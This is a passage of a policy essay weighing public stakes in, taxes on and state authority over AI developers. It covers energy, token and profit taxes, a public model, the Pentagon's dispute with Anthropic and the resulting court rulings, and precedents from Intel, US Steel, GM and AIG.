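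Sanders and Schneier's argument about favouritism between companies is stronger. An industry-wide tax brings in money whichever developer succeeds. If a start-up takes half of OpenAI's customers, the government may lose no tax revenue, but a fund that owns OpenAI shares would lose a great deal. A fund with equal stakes in every large developer would have less reason to favour one of them, though it would still lose money if a newcomer outside the fund displaced them all.

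### Taxing electricity, tokens and profits

Sanders and Schneier point to Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal for an excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity) on the energy data centres use. Data centre operators would normally pay the tax first. AI developers that rent computers there would face higher rents, and their customers would probably face higher prices.

Under an electricity tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a data centre that drew a constant gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, would owe about $88 million a year. If American data centres used 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which is the right order of magnitude, the tax would raise $2 billion. That is about $6 per resident, the same as the yearly payment from a 5% stake in OpenAI at its March valuation. To give everyone $1,000 a year, the tax would have to be $1.70 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 20 times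 what large American users pay for electricity.

Companies could reduce their tax bill by using more efficient chips, which most supporters of the tax would welcome. They could also build data centres abroad and serve Americans from there. If the law taxed only power from the grid, they could install their own gas turbines. If it taxed only AI, they would have a reason to label AI work as something else, since the same data centres also run email, video and banking systems.

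A token tax would charge for use of the models instead. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers commonly charge business customers by the token. Sanders and Schneier expect a token tax to have "much the same effect" as the energy tax, but a more efficient chip would reduce the energy tax without changing the token tax. A flat token tax would also fall most heavily on cheap models. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would raise the price of a model that costs 20 cents per million by 50%, but the price of one that costs $20 by only 0.5%.

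Legislators could fix that by taxing a percentage of the price, but then a developer would owe nothing for offering a free chatbot or using its own model for research. Companies could avoid a flat tax by redesigning their models so that each token carries more text, and customers could avoid it by running an open model on their own machines, where nobody counts the tokens.

Taxing profits is the most familiar option. Axios mentions suggestions that AI companies share a percentage of their pre-tax income, and quotes the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston: "JUST. TAX. THEM." A company's shareholders would bear most of the cost, at least at first. Companies without profits would owe nothing, which would spare struggling start-ups but also OpenAI while it was losing money. Once profitable, a developer could lower its taxable profit by deducting research and new data centres, or by having a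 subsidiary in a low-tax country own the model and charge the American business for using it.

A special tax on developers would not cover any profits that AI brings to the companies that use it, but a higher general corporate tax would. In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing the machines that replace people, much as governments tax workers' incomes. It is hard to decide which machine replaced whom, though. For example, a new company that does all its bookkeeping with AI hasn't replaced an accountant if it never hired one.

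None of these taxes alone would give the public everything a stake might. Revenue from an energy or token tax would rise with AI use but not directly with profits, so the public would gain less than from a stake if a few developers became enormously profitable. But the government could collect the tax straight away, without waiting for dividends or selling shares.

### A public model

None of these taxes would give the public a say in how companies build AI. Sanders and Schneier propose an AI Public Option to do that, named after the American idea of a government health-insurance plan that competes with private ones. A federal or state government would set up public institutions to develop and run AI models under democratic control. Private companies could carry on as before, but they would have to match or beat the public model to win business. A company that raised its prices sharply or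 exploited users' data would risk losing users to the public model.

They distinguish this from "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should invest in its own AI infrastructure. They argue that large technology companies often use that phrase to sell to governments, and that the public can end up paying for systems it doesn't control.

Sanders and Schneier's example is Apertus, a language model that researchers at two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They used Alps, an existing public supercomputer powered by renewable energy. The project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a grant from the centre and help from the AI platform Hugging Face and the telecoms company Swisscom, which is majority-owned by the Swiss state. The team trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in more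 than 1,800 languages, leaving out material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. Sanders and Schneier call the data "appropriately licensed", which is a little generous, because website owners who didn't opt out may not have given permission.

The larger of the two versions has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below the 10<sup>25</sup> at which Senator Sanders's bill starts to cover a model. Renting the computers for a run of that size would cost about $10 million to $20 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the model for users. The energy tax in the example above would cover the computing for about 100 such runs a year. Competing with the leading developers would cost far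 more. OpenAI said it had raised $122 billion in a single funding round, though Mallaby estimates that it really raised about a third of that.

Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance tests, but they rate it far ahead on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European Union rules, including copyright. They don't say how many people use it, which matters because a public model puts pressure on companies only if customers would switch.

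A weaker public model may be enough for translating a letter or summarising a council meeting, because many people don't need the strongest system. It would put little competitive pressure on AI companies in harder work such as writing complex software or doing research, where customers pay for the best model they can get. Private developers also give away open models that anyone can run, so some cheap competition already exists. The stronger argument for Apertus is that its makers have published how they built it, so outsiders can study its training data and methods and compare it with private models they suspect of a slant. Public institutions would also gain staff who know how to build these systems and could advise regulators.

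However, a public model would be closer to the "government AI" that Sacks warned about than a minority shareholding in OpenAI would. Officials who wanted to change its answers wouldn't need to persuade a board or threaten a company, because its developers would work for the state. "Democratic control" doesn't settle who would decide what the model says about the government. Public broadcasters face a similar risk. An American federal model would also have to follow whatever standard of neutrality the sitting president imposed, unless Congress protected it.

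The Swiss arrangement reduces this risk in two ways. Universities built the model, and the team released it for anyone to download. If a minister ordered a slanted new version, people could compare it with the copies already in use, which the minister couldn't recall. In the United States, several states could build their own models, so no single official would be in charge of them all. These protections work best when people have good alternatives, which is also when a public model is least needed.

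A public model could also create a regulatory conflict of interest, though a different one from the one Sanders and Schneier want to avoid. A government that runs its own model competes with private developers while regulating them, and could be tempted to hold back their releases or steer public contracts to itself. It would help to keep the model's budget and managers separate from the agencies that review private models, and to let other public bodies choose whichever model suits them best.

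## State authority over AI companies without ownership

Someone can want the government to have a lot of power over AI without wanting it to own AI companies. The Trump administration took this position in its dispute with Anthropic, arguing that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use AI and that no private company should be able to overrule them. A similar argument applies to the release of dangerous models.

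Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in February 2026 that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. Wilkins and Tucker made much the same complaint from the left, pointing out that voters don't elect OpenAI's board.

The case for state authority over military uses of AI is based on accountability and reliability. Soldiers answer to civilian officials, who answer to voters, while a supplier answers to its owners. A missile maker doesn't choose the targets, but an AI company that can forbid lawful uses of its models gains a say in military operations that no voter gave it. A commander might also discover the restriction in the middle of a mission. The argument for state authority over model releases is that they can harm outsiders. A developer earns money from a model that can help with cyberattacks, but the victims never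 agreed to the risk. Officials may also know from classified intelligence about threats that the company is unaware of.

Anthropic accepts much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. He claimed only that a company may decline to supply its product for a few uses, and that a rule permitting all lawful uses restricts less than it appears to, because Congress wrote the existing law before AI could sift through large amounts of data about Americans. The natural reply is that Congress should change the law, since a company has no mandate to fill the gap. Until it does, however, "all lawful uses" means in practice any use the government's own lawyers approve, often in secret.

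In the first half of 2026, officials used this kind of authority twice against Anthropic and once against OpenAI. The government owned no shares in either company.

### The Pentagon's terms

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly agreed on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a person deciding to.

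These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) used the government version of Claude, and it had no technical way to enforce them. The department worked with the company under such restrictions for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

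In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

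Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Lin's order, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second implied it was essential to national security.

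Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among the agencies that then ended or suspended their use of Claude.

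### Two laws with different definitions

The formal designation relied on two laws. Both let officials exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the risk differently in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress acted in 2010 on attacks against military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
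| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the only court allowed to review it |
| Result so far | Lin set the designation aside in August | The appeals court upheld the exclusion in September |

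The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that a company executive had questioned Claude's use in an ongoing operation. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, cites press reports that the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

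Lin found little in the record to support the fear of sabotage. Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new version, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the department's use of Claude in the operation Michael mentioned.

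The government's own conduct also weakened its case. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Lin thought officials who feared sabotage would have done neither.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court weighed the risk differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On the point about installed models, Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as answering that the department can't use AI systems "trapped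 in amber". It will need new versions, and Anthropic will decide how to train them.

That answer has some merit, because testing a new model can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But this is true of every developer's models, so the department has reason to be careful with all of them. Anthropic differed in having said openly which uses it wouldn't allow. A cautious buyer might well prefer a supplier with no such limits. But a company planning sabotage would presumably have signed the contract, so it is harder to treat open limits as a sign of hidden sabotage.

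The majority avoided that difficulty by holding that the 2018 law doesn't require hostile intent. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it to deny a function, whatever the company's motive.

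Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the use of "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute shows that Congress meant deceptive acts by people who intend harm. Frazier (2026) makes a related objection in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to different threats. Henderson's reading seems more natural. Software companies routinely control what their products do and prohibit some uses, so the majority's definition could cover almost any supplier that enforces its terms.

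Even so, the two courts' decisions on the statutes are compatible because the definitions differ. Lin ruled against the government under the older law, which requires an adversary. The majority ruled for the government under the other law and, according to Bot Mutiny, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older one.

### The refusal and the criticism

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety were protected and that the measures against it were serious, but they clearly disagreed about whether the arguments led to the measures.

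Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The department gave Anthropic a large contract in 2025 even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The department acted only when the company refused the contract term. The majority put little weight on Hegseth's insults because he also complained at length about the refusal in the same post.

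Lin began instead with the restrictions, which Anthropic had kept for years while officials praised its work. Nobody called the company a risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The timing can't settle the question, because Anthropic refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement on February 26. The memorandum is better evidence for Lin's view, since the publicity is one of the reasons given in it. She also relied on a court filing in which the government said the department worried about hidden changes to Claude, whatever the department's contractual rights. Lin took this to mean that signing the contract wouldn't have protected Anthropic. That inference is weaker,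 because Hegseth had implied in his ultimatum three days earlier that signing would resolve the dispute.

The courts also applied slightly different legal tests. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. In San Francisco, it had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove it would have done the same without that motive.

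More importantly, the courts reviewed different measures. The appeals court considered only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a failed contract negotiation can explain. Lin also considered Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. A disagreement about military terms doesn't explain why the Department of Veterans Affairs should stop using Claude, or why a company that makes aircraft parts shouldn't use it for payroll. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for these wider measures. She held that the older law didn't authorise them at all.

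### Where the litigation stands

On March 26, Lin first blocked the measures before her with a preliminary injunction that left the department free to choose another supplier. The government appealed a week later to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but didn't ask for an emergency pause of the injunction.

Anthropic did not get the same protection in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to pause the exclusion under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It agreed to hear the case quickly.

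At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the department had used the designation because it needed to act fast. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The split rulings meant Anthropic couldn't take on new defence contracts but could continue its work for other agencies.

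Lin issued her final judgment on August 27. She ruled for Anthropic on free speech, on its right to be heard before being punished, and on most of its other claims, but rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded the president's powers. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25.

Neither dispute is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed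 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the other case, both sides had agreed to pause the Ninth Circuit appeal over the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against the August judgment as well.

### What the Pentagon gained

Officials didn't get the contract term they wanted from Anthropic, but they removed Claude from the military's systems and showed other suppliers how much business they could lose by refusing. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration.

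Hegseth's order to contractors gave the Pentagon far more power over Anthropic than its own spending did, because the order threatened Anthropic's sales to companies that were spending their own money. Judge Lin blocked the order, so the courts have so far left the Pentagon able to stop buying from Anthropic, as any large customer could, and to apply a damaging label to the company.

The designation may matter more to the next supplier. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If several companies can supply models of similar quality, the Pentagon can probably get the terms it wants from one of them without threatening any, so the designation looks unnecessary for equipping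 the armed forces.

The dispute was about who could use Claude and for what. Officials didn't ask Anthropic to change what Claude tells the public, and dropping two clauses from the military contract wouldn't have changed any of Claude's answers. The federal rules on political neutrality in purchased models, however, do concern answers. The government also complained about refusals, including some at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix that problem, as it might have for any large customer.

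The appeals court's reasoning bears more directly on the government's power over what a model says. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and the majority treated the company's control over its model's behaviour as part of the risk. Officials could use that reasoning to exclude a model because they disliked the values its maker had trained into it. The exclusion would apply only to government systems and contractors' work on them, but a developer that didn't want to maintain two sets of values might change the public version too.

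Officials can also influence information by discouraging AI companies from speaking. Thirty-eight people in the AI industry told Lin that the measures threatened to chill professional debate about the technology's dangers. The public gets much of its knowledge about AI from people in the industry, so officials who frighten them into silence limit what the public learns, even without changing any chatbot's output.

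### Two models withdrawn for 18 days

In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models by letter, after a report of a weakness in their safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for 18 days.

The Pentagon had negotiated for months, threatened Anthropic and gone to court without getting the company's two clauses removed. The Commerce Department made two products unavailable to everyone with a single letter. Breaking export law can bring large fines and prison sentences, whereas a customer can only refuse to buy. Export law therefore gives the government more power over a model's availability than most shareholders have. A 5% stake in Anthropic, for example, would give the government no right to withdraw a model.

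The security case for state authority is strongest for the power to take a model offline. A company that loses money every day its model is offline isn't the best judge of whether its safeguards are good enough, and the people who might be harmed have no say in its decision. But this power could also make weaknesses harder to find, because developers have less reason to look for flaws and tell officials about them if one report can take a product off the market for weeks.

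The Commerce Department can impose export controls on a single company without first publishing a rule. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed licences to sell its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia. The department published general rules on such chips that October, which showed other companies the limits. Companies also have fewer ways to challenge an export control than a procurement decision, because Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. Several of Anthropic's successful claims before Judge Lin relied on that law. A company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution.

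The June letter controlled who could use the models. It could also have affected their answers indirectly, because an official who decides when a model's safeguards are strong enough has some influence over which requests it refuses. Most people would want officials to have that influence over requests about weapons or hacking. But an official could define a security weakness so broadly that it includes a chatbot discussing a leaked document or criticising a war. There is no sign that Commerce did this, but outsiders have little chance to check when officials use this power by private letter.

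### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 and first offered the model to customers that the government had approved. The White House denied that OpenAI needed its approval, despite Lutnick's reported warning to Altman.

Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense. An official without the legal power to block a release can still prevent it if the company believes that ignoring a request will harm its business. Anthropic had lost the use of two models that month, and the Pentagon had spent the spring trying to exclude it from government work. OpenAI's executives had good reason to consider this when Lutnick called.

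This is an example of informal pressure, in which officials use threats or favours, without a legal order, to change what a private company does. Like a phone call from a large shareholder, such pressure may leave nothing to challenge in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not suppress speech by pressuring a speaker's business partners. To use that ruling, OpenAI would have had to sue an administration to which it was hoping to give 5% of its shares, and prove both that Lutnick made a threat and that the threat was aimed at speech.

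A staged release can make sense when a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, because the people who maintain important systems need time to repair them before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it offered Mythos to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic chose those organisations itself and briefed officials, whereas the government approved the first users of GPT-5.6.

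Early access is worth money because a security firm or bank that gets a better model several weeks before its competitors can use the time to win customers. An administration that approves the early users can reward its friends, or appear to, and a company hoping for early access has a reason to stay on good terms with officials. The government gains this power over who uses AI without influencing what GPT-5.6 says.

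OpenAI's delay also changed what the voluntary testing agreements meant. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its agreements let government experts test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but gave them no power to stop a release.

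On its own, a testing agreement is the mildest of the state ties. Testers learn what a model can do, and the company decides what to do about it. The agreement becomes more like a licence when another official can use the results to justify an export control, or can simply phone the chief executive. Developers then need permission in practice, but they don't know what standard they must meet or how long the decision will take.

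### Orders and published rules

Anthropic and others have asked for a process set out in statute and published in advance. The law could specify which models need testing, what counts as failing, who decides and by when, and how a company can appeal. It would give officials clearer power to stop a dangerous release than they have now. It would also make it harder for them to treat companies differently for political reasons, because anyone could compare their decisions with the rule.

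The main argument for discretion is speed. Developers release new models every few months, and legislatures can't foresee what the next ones will be able to do. Officials who learn that a model can break into hospital networks shouldn't have to wait for a hearing. Publishing tests can also help developers train their models to pass them, and publicly explaining a weakness could show attackers how to exploit it. Companies with large legal departments would probably find a formal process easier than start-ups would, which is one reason free-market critics such as Thierer dislike licensing.

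A law could allow for emergencies by letting officials act first and justify themselves afterwards. The 2018 supply-chain law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but it lets an agency head delay both when there is an urgent threat. In Anthropic's case, the department claimed urgency, gave fuller reasons on March 19 and rejected the company's objections on June 3. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit held that any mistake in skipping the earlier notice no longer mattered because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. If courts accept late notice as a remedy, an agency risks little by claiming an emergency. A better safeguard would be for the order to lapse after a few weeks unless officials proved their case to someone outside the department.

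The two laws used against Anthropic also show that procedural requirements can achieve little without a narrow definition and a court willing to enforce it. Both laws require officials to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which other measures the department had considered, and counted this against the department. But the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of slowly investigating how each contractor used Claude.

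The clearest new rules since then have come from these courts, and they favor different sides. Under Lin's judgment, officials can't use a contract dispute to justify a campaign against a company. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, enforcing an open restriction may be enough to make a contractor a supply-chain risk. CCIA argues that this turns a protection against foreign spying into a way of coercing suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is binding unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it, so a developer negotiating with the Pentagon now has to take it into account.

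Hegseth's January instruction was closer to the kind of rule Anthropic's supporters want, because it gave every supplier advance notice that the department would buy AI only if it could use it for any lawful purpose. A company that disliked the condition could sell to someone else. People can reasonably object to the condition, and Congress could forbid it. But if Hegseth had applied it and then let Anthropic's contract end, elected officials would have kept their control over military decisions and Anthropic would have kept its other customers.

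A government that owned a stake in an AI company would have a conflict of interest when using these discretionary powers. If the government had already held shares in OpenAI in June, the letter that took two Anthropic models off the market would have helped a company it part-owned. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government could have told whether the shareholding had influenced the decision.

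## Whether a public stake can pay out without giving officials control

A company can easily issue shares that pay dividends and carry no votes. Google's parent, Alphabet, has had non-voting shares on the stock market since 2014. Keeping a government that owns such shares out of the company's decisions is harder, because the government also taxes and regulates the company and may buy from it.

The US government has tried several arrangements. It took a large stake in Intel but gave up most of its freedom to vote its shares. At US Steel, it took veto powers but no claim on the profits. After the 2008 crash, it held majority stakes in General Motors and AIG and said it would leave their managers alone.

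### Intel's restricted votes

The government's 9.9% stake in Intel cost an average of $20.47 a share. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Commerce Department agreed to take 274.6 million shares at $20.74 in return for $5.7 billion of grants the government had already promised. Another 158.7 million shares, priced at $20.00, went into escrow. The department receives them as it pays Intel $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips.

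Besides giving Intel money, the agreement cancels the company's obligations under the original grant as far as the law allows, except those tied to Secure Enclave. The government therefore gave up one kind of control over Intel when it became a shareholder.

The department must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, and against any others. It can vote as it likes on a proposal that would:

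- make Intel break the agreement;
- end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government;
- seriously damage Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement.

These terms keep officials from steering the company, but they also strengthen its managers. If every shareholder votes on a proposal that the board opposes, the government's 9.9% counts against it, so supporters need about 55.5% of the remaining votes to win. Intel warned investors that the deal would reduce their influence in this way. Non-voting shares would not have that effect.

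The exception for Intel's relationship with the government could matter a great deal at an AI developer. If the government held OpenAI shares on the same terms and investors proposed that the company stop working for the Pentagon, officials could probably vote against the proposal whatever the board recommended.

The government also holds warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. They expire after five years, and the government can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. In late October 2026, the government's stake was worth about $41 billion, or roughly $95 a share. At that price, the government would gain about $18 billion by using the warrants, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrants carry no vote, but they give Intel a strong reason to keep the foundry. A right to money can therefore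 work much like a veto if the payment depends on what the company decides.

Officials seem to have left many of Intel's internal decisions alone. Mallaby says in the podcast with Patterson that the company has cut about 15% of its workforce since the deal, although creating jobs was one of the aims of the law that paid for the stake. But the government's promise to stay passive covered only its votes as a shareholder, so it didn't stop officials from looking for customers for Intel's chips.

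Even the written limits are less secure than they would be in a contract between two companies. The department can change the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws, and Intel told investors that enforcing a contract against the government is inherently uncertain.

### A veto without a dividend

The government can't sell its golden share in US Steel or collect a dividend on it, according to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. The share lets the government block cuts to promised investment, changes to the company's name or headquarters, transfers of jobs or production abroad, large purchases of American competitors and some plant closures.

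The share also comes with the right to appoint one "independent" director. In November 2025 President Trump appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. A government lawyer can qualify because "independent" usually means that a director has no ties to the company's management. But Shapiro is hardly independent of the president, whose letter links the appointment to Shapiro's government job.

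That letter, Trump (2025), *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, begins its account of the arrangement with "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". S&P Global reports that while Trump is president, the company's charter requires written consent from him or a person he chooses, and at other times from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter thus gives Trump a personal veto that his successors will not automatically have.

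The government didn't have to use the veto to keep steel processing going at the plant in Granite City, Illinois. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing slabs there but keep the roughly 800 workers on full pay. According to the Associated Press' *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel's decision to stop processing steel*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and the company reversed its decision. US Steel said it had found a solution but wouldn't discuss the White House's account.

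Anyone who looked only at formal vetoes would therefore find no sign that the government had intervened.

Trump also had power over the company apart from the golden share. In his order approving the takeover, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (Trump, 2025), he reserved the right to issue further orders to protect national security. The golden share made the threat quicker and more specific, but US Steel had reason to listen to the president even without it.

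### General Motors, Chrysler and AIG

The size of a government's stake is a poor guide to its formal control. The clearest comparison is between Intel and Chrysler, because the government held almost the same percentage of each company.

| Company | Government's stake | Directors chosen by the government |
|---|---|---|
| AIG, 2010 | Nearly 80% | 2 of 13 |
| General Motors, 2010 | 60.8% | 10 of 13 |
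| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | None |
| Chrysler, 2010 | 9.85% | 3 of 9 |
| US Steel, 2025 | One golden share | 1 |

The figures for directors in 2010 come from *Financial Assistance* (2010), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The carmakers' percentages come from the GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program*.

The Obama administration didn't want to run these companies. The GAO told Congress that the administration's published principles were to sell the shares as soon as possible, manage them in a "hands-off, commercial manner" and vote only on core matters such as electing directors. At AIG, the government went further and put its shares in a trust, with trustees appointed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

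The rescue loans gave the government more specific power. General Motors had to try to keep its American production to at least 90% of the level in its business plan, and Chrysler had to meet a separate production target. Both had to follow rules on executives' pay and expenses. General Motors also had to send the Treasury a monthly report whose contents the Treasury could specify. The GAO observed that the Treasury had promised not to use its stakes for social policy, yet officials said these conditions partly reflected the administration's views on the responsible use of taxpayers' money.

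The administration's most dramatic intervention came before it owned any General Motors shares. In March 2009 it made Rick Wagoner, the chief executive, resign as the company sought more government loans. A lender that a company can't replace may have more power over it than a majority shareholder does.

It is less clear how far officials interfered afterwards. The main dispute is about pensions at Delphi, a parts maker that General Motors had once owned. When Delphi went bankrupt, General Motors topped up the pensions of some unionised retirees but not those of salaried staff. The bailout's special inspector general found that the Treasury had pushed for the union top-ups to avoid a strike and finish the bankruptcy quickly. Dayton Daily News' *Feds didn't restore Delphi pensions because retirees had 'no leverage'* quotes the inspector general's report as saying that the Treasury's team "was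 supposed to be advisory in nature, but often was not". According to Washington Examiner's *General Motors bailout czar downplayed role in Delphi union pension deal*, General Motors managers told the inspector general they felt the Treasury was in control because it was the purchaser.

The GAO, by contrast, had found that court filings and statements from both sides suggested the Treasury had deferred to the company's business judgment. The managers' testimony seems more informative, because court filings would not record that a manager felt unable to refuse, though the managers had some reason to blame the Treasury for an unpopular decision. Both accounts could be true if the managers chose what they thought their new owner wanted.

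Members of Congress had never promised to be hands-off, and they influenced some of General Motors' business decisions. The company had planned to cut its American dealerships from 6,375 at the end of 2008 to between 3,600 and 3,800 by the end of 2010. In December 2009 Congress gave the rejected dealers a right to arbitration, and the company offered to take several hundred of them back. Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the bailouts, also persuaded General Motors' chief executive to keep a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district open for more than a year longer.

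The AIG trust kept politicians from voting the shares, but the public still did not see AIG as an ordinary private company. In March 2009 the company paid about $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division whose losses had nearly destroyed it. The House voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90%. The bill never became law, but AIG's chief executive asked the best-paid recipients to return at least half of the money. If every American received a yearly payment from OpenAI, legislators would probably take a similar interest in what the company paid its staff, and perhaps in what its chatbot said about politicians.

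### Gulf money in American developers

Gulf governments already own shares in American AI developers but have little formal power over them. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in xAI and Anthropic. The companies have not published all the rights that came with these investments, but neither fund is known to have a seat on a developer's board.

The best-documented case is a block of non-voting Anthropic shares that belonged to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. In 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state investor, agreed to buy about $500 million worth. Anthropic's executives had ruled out a Saudi buyer for national-security reasons, which suggests they cared who held even non-voting shares.

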